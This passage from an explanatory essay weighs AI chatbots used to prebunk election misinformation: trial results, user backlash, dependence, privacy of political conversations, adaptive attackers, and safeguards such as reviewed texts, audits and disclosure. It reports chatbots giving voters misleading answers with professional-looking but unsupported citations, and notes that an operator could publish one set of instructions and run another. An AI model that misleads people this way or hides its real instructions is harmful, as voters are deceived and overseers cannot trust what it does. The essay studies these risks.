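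Tobacco is a harder test. For decades, critics accused cigarette companies of conspiring to hide the dangers of smoking, and in 2006 a US court found that the companies had indeed deceived the public. The accusation's mix of fear and conspiracy is close to the core of the pattern Guo and colleagues identified in misinformation, so people trained to notice that pattern would have had some reason to distrust the accusation.

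Guo and colleagues also tested their briefing on 749 American adults. Participants got better at telling true claims from false ones when the subject was unfamiliar, by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), but the average gain across all claims wasn't statistically significant. The briefing didn't make participants doubt true claims, whose average rating was almost identical in all five groups (5.08 to 5.09 out of 7). This is reassuring about ordinary news, but the true claims came from news outlets and official sources, and none was one that officials were denying at the time.

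Teaching techniques is therefore more neutral than refuting claims, but not completely neutral, and its neutrality also depends on the examples chosen. Issue-based prebunking is easiest to defend when an authority determines the fact in question, as lawmakers do when they set the deadline for registering to vote. It is harder to defend on a question such as whether a virus is airborne, because an organisation's announcement can be wrong.

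### Resistance, dependence and wariness

Average effects can hide people who react badly. Wardle and colleagues read the transcripts of the DebunkBot trial to see why some participants resisted. One wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Another told the chatbot that it was "a pile of wires and electrical impulses" and should take a hike. Some dismissed it as gullible for trusting official sources. The researchers call this negative anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human failings to a machine and use them as a reason to ignore it. Others argued that liberals program all chatbots.

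Wardle and colleagues suggest that such conversations may have reinforced these people's beliefs, and that their distrust could spread to other chatbots. The transcripts make this plausible but can't establish it, since someone may reply angrily without their belief changing. A better test would compare how many people believed more strongly after a debunking conversation with how many did after an unrelated one. The Caltech trial showed no sign of a backfire on average among Republicans, though it could have missed one in a small group.

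Prebunking should provoke less of this anger than debunking, because most of its audience doesn't yet hold the belief. For committed believers, the simplest precaution is to let them leave and to have the chatbot stop arguing when they tell it to.

A second possible side effect is dependence. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a shift from choosing among sources to reading a single answer. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have been recommending candidates. But people can ask for advice and still make their own decisions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Los Angeles voter who asked Claude about the mayoral race also asked it for links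 to progressive groups she could consult.

None of this shows that AI-delivered prebunking makes people dependent. It might make them more self-reliant, because a good lesson leaves people able to spot the next falsehood by themselves. A live assistant that flags every suspicious statement is more likely to make people dependent, because they never need to learn what makes a statement suspicious. To find out, researchers could give people either a lesson or a live assistant for several weeks, then test how well both groups spot falsehoods without help.

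The third side effect, wariness of honest persuasion, has the strongest evidence. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, warnings about political bias made people more likely to keep a mistaken belief when a chatbot correctly argued against it. This is a particular problem for AI-delivered prebunking, because a chatbot that teaches people to distrust persuasive chatbots also gives them a reason to distrust its own lesson. It could address this by explaining who runs it and what it is meant to persuade people of, and by inviting them to check its claims elsewhere.

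### What political conversations reveal

Unlike people reading an article, people talking to a chatbot may reveal their politics, health and fears. Wardle and colleagues note that researchers often publish such conversations in full so that others can check their work, and that removing names may not be enough to hide who took part. The DebunkBot researchers removed personal information, but this isn't yet standard practice.

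The risk could be greater outside research, because the conversations are valuable to anyone who wants to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that past conversations can be used to train a model to pick more persuasive replies. A popular prebunking chatbot could collect tens of thousands of conversations within days, including the reasons people give for their beliefs and the answers that changed their minds. If the operator sold this data or lost it to hackers, attackers could use it to train their own models in the same way.

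There is no well-documented case of this happening with a prebunking service, but few such services exist, and the precautions are easy enough to take anyway. The operator can avoid requiring an account, delete conversations quickly and promise not to use them for advertising or training. Researchers who need transcripts could share them only with approved colleagues, an arrangement Wardle and colleagues call tiered access.

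### Attackers who learn the lesson

The people a public prebunking campaign warns about can watch it too. If it teaches voters to notice emotional language, an attacker can use calmer language instead. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that knowing misinformation's usual strategies could also help someone write more persuasive falsehoods.

There is almost no evidence that attackers adapt to prebunking, partly because no prebunking campaign has been strong enough to give them much reason to. Storm-1516's record suggests that old methods still work. CFR notes that the group made a similar false accusation against Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, in the previous election cycle, two years before the Talarico video.

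Attackers who adapt to prebunking by giving up emotional language may attract less attention on social media, which would be a benefit. In conversation, they would lose little, because chatbots already persuade best with facts and evidence. A campaign against emotional manipulation could therefore push attackers towards the approach that works better and is harder to spot.

The practical response is to vary the lessons and keep checking them against new misinformation. Trials could also include an attacker who has read the prebunking message and tries to get around it, as security researchers do when they test software. Kanaan and colleagues list adaptive attacks among the things their tests of language models left out.

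### Which safeguards do the most

Using fixed, reviewed texts is the strongest safeguard. A reviewer can check every word, planted web pages can't change the text later, and readers don't have to reveal anything. Fixed texts also seem to lose little effectiveness, since the article in the trial by Linegar and colleagues did at least as well as the chatbot. But someone has to update them when rules change, and a reviewer who shares the operator's mistaken beliefs or political bias won't notice them in the text.

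Citing sources helps less than it appears to. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between a model's citation habits and its accuracy. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the answers in the Forum AI study that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. NPR cites a study in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews were not supported by the cited sources. Citations are still useful to a reviewer or journalist who will open them. An election chatbot should also link to the state's official website, which AI platforms did less than half the time in a study by the States United Democracy Center.

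The European Union now legally requires some disclosure of AI use. *AI Transparency in European News Media* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026) explains that a disclosure rule for AI-generated text published to inform the public began to apply on 2 August 2026. The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility, which gives publishers a reason to review. But AI labels hardly change a text's influence, so telling people who is trying to persuade them would be more useful.

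Publishing a chatbot's instructions would let outsiders see which beliefs it is supposed to change. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to publish the full instructions, the model version and any later processing. But DebunkBot wrote 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions, and nobody could have predicted most of them from reading that paragraph. An operator could also publish one set of instructions and use another.

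Outside audits can catch both problems if auditors test the version the public uses. De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six models through interfaces for developers, which may lack the consumer apps' safeguards, and asked each question only once. Audits can lead to fixes. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that its search summaries had failed, those questions no longer produced a summary. Such fixes may not prevent similar failures, which is a good reason for the continuous independent monitoring that the EBU wants. Auditors also need to see some real conversations, so users should be able to choose whether to share theirs.

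Making a service opt-in answers much of the objection about paternalism and keeps the chatbot away from people it would only anger, but it also limits the service to the roughly 1% of people who accept such invitations. A reasonable compromise is a notice that interrupts people for a few seconds, can be dismissed, and links to a longer lesson.
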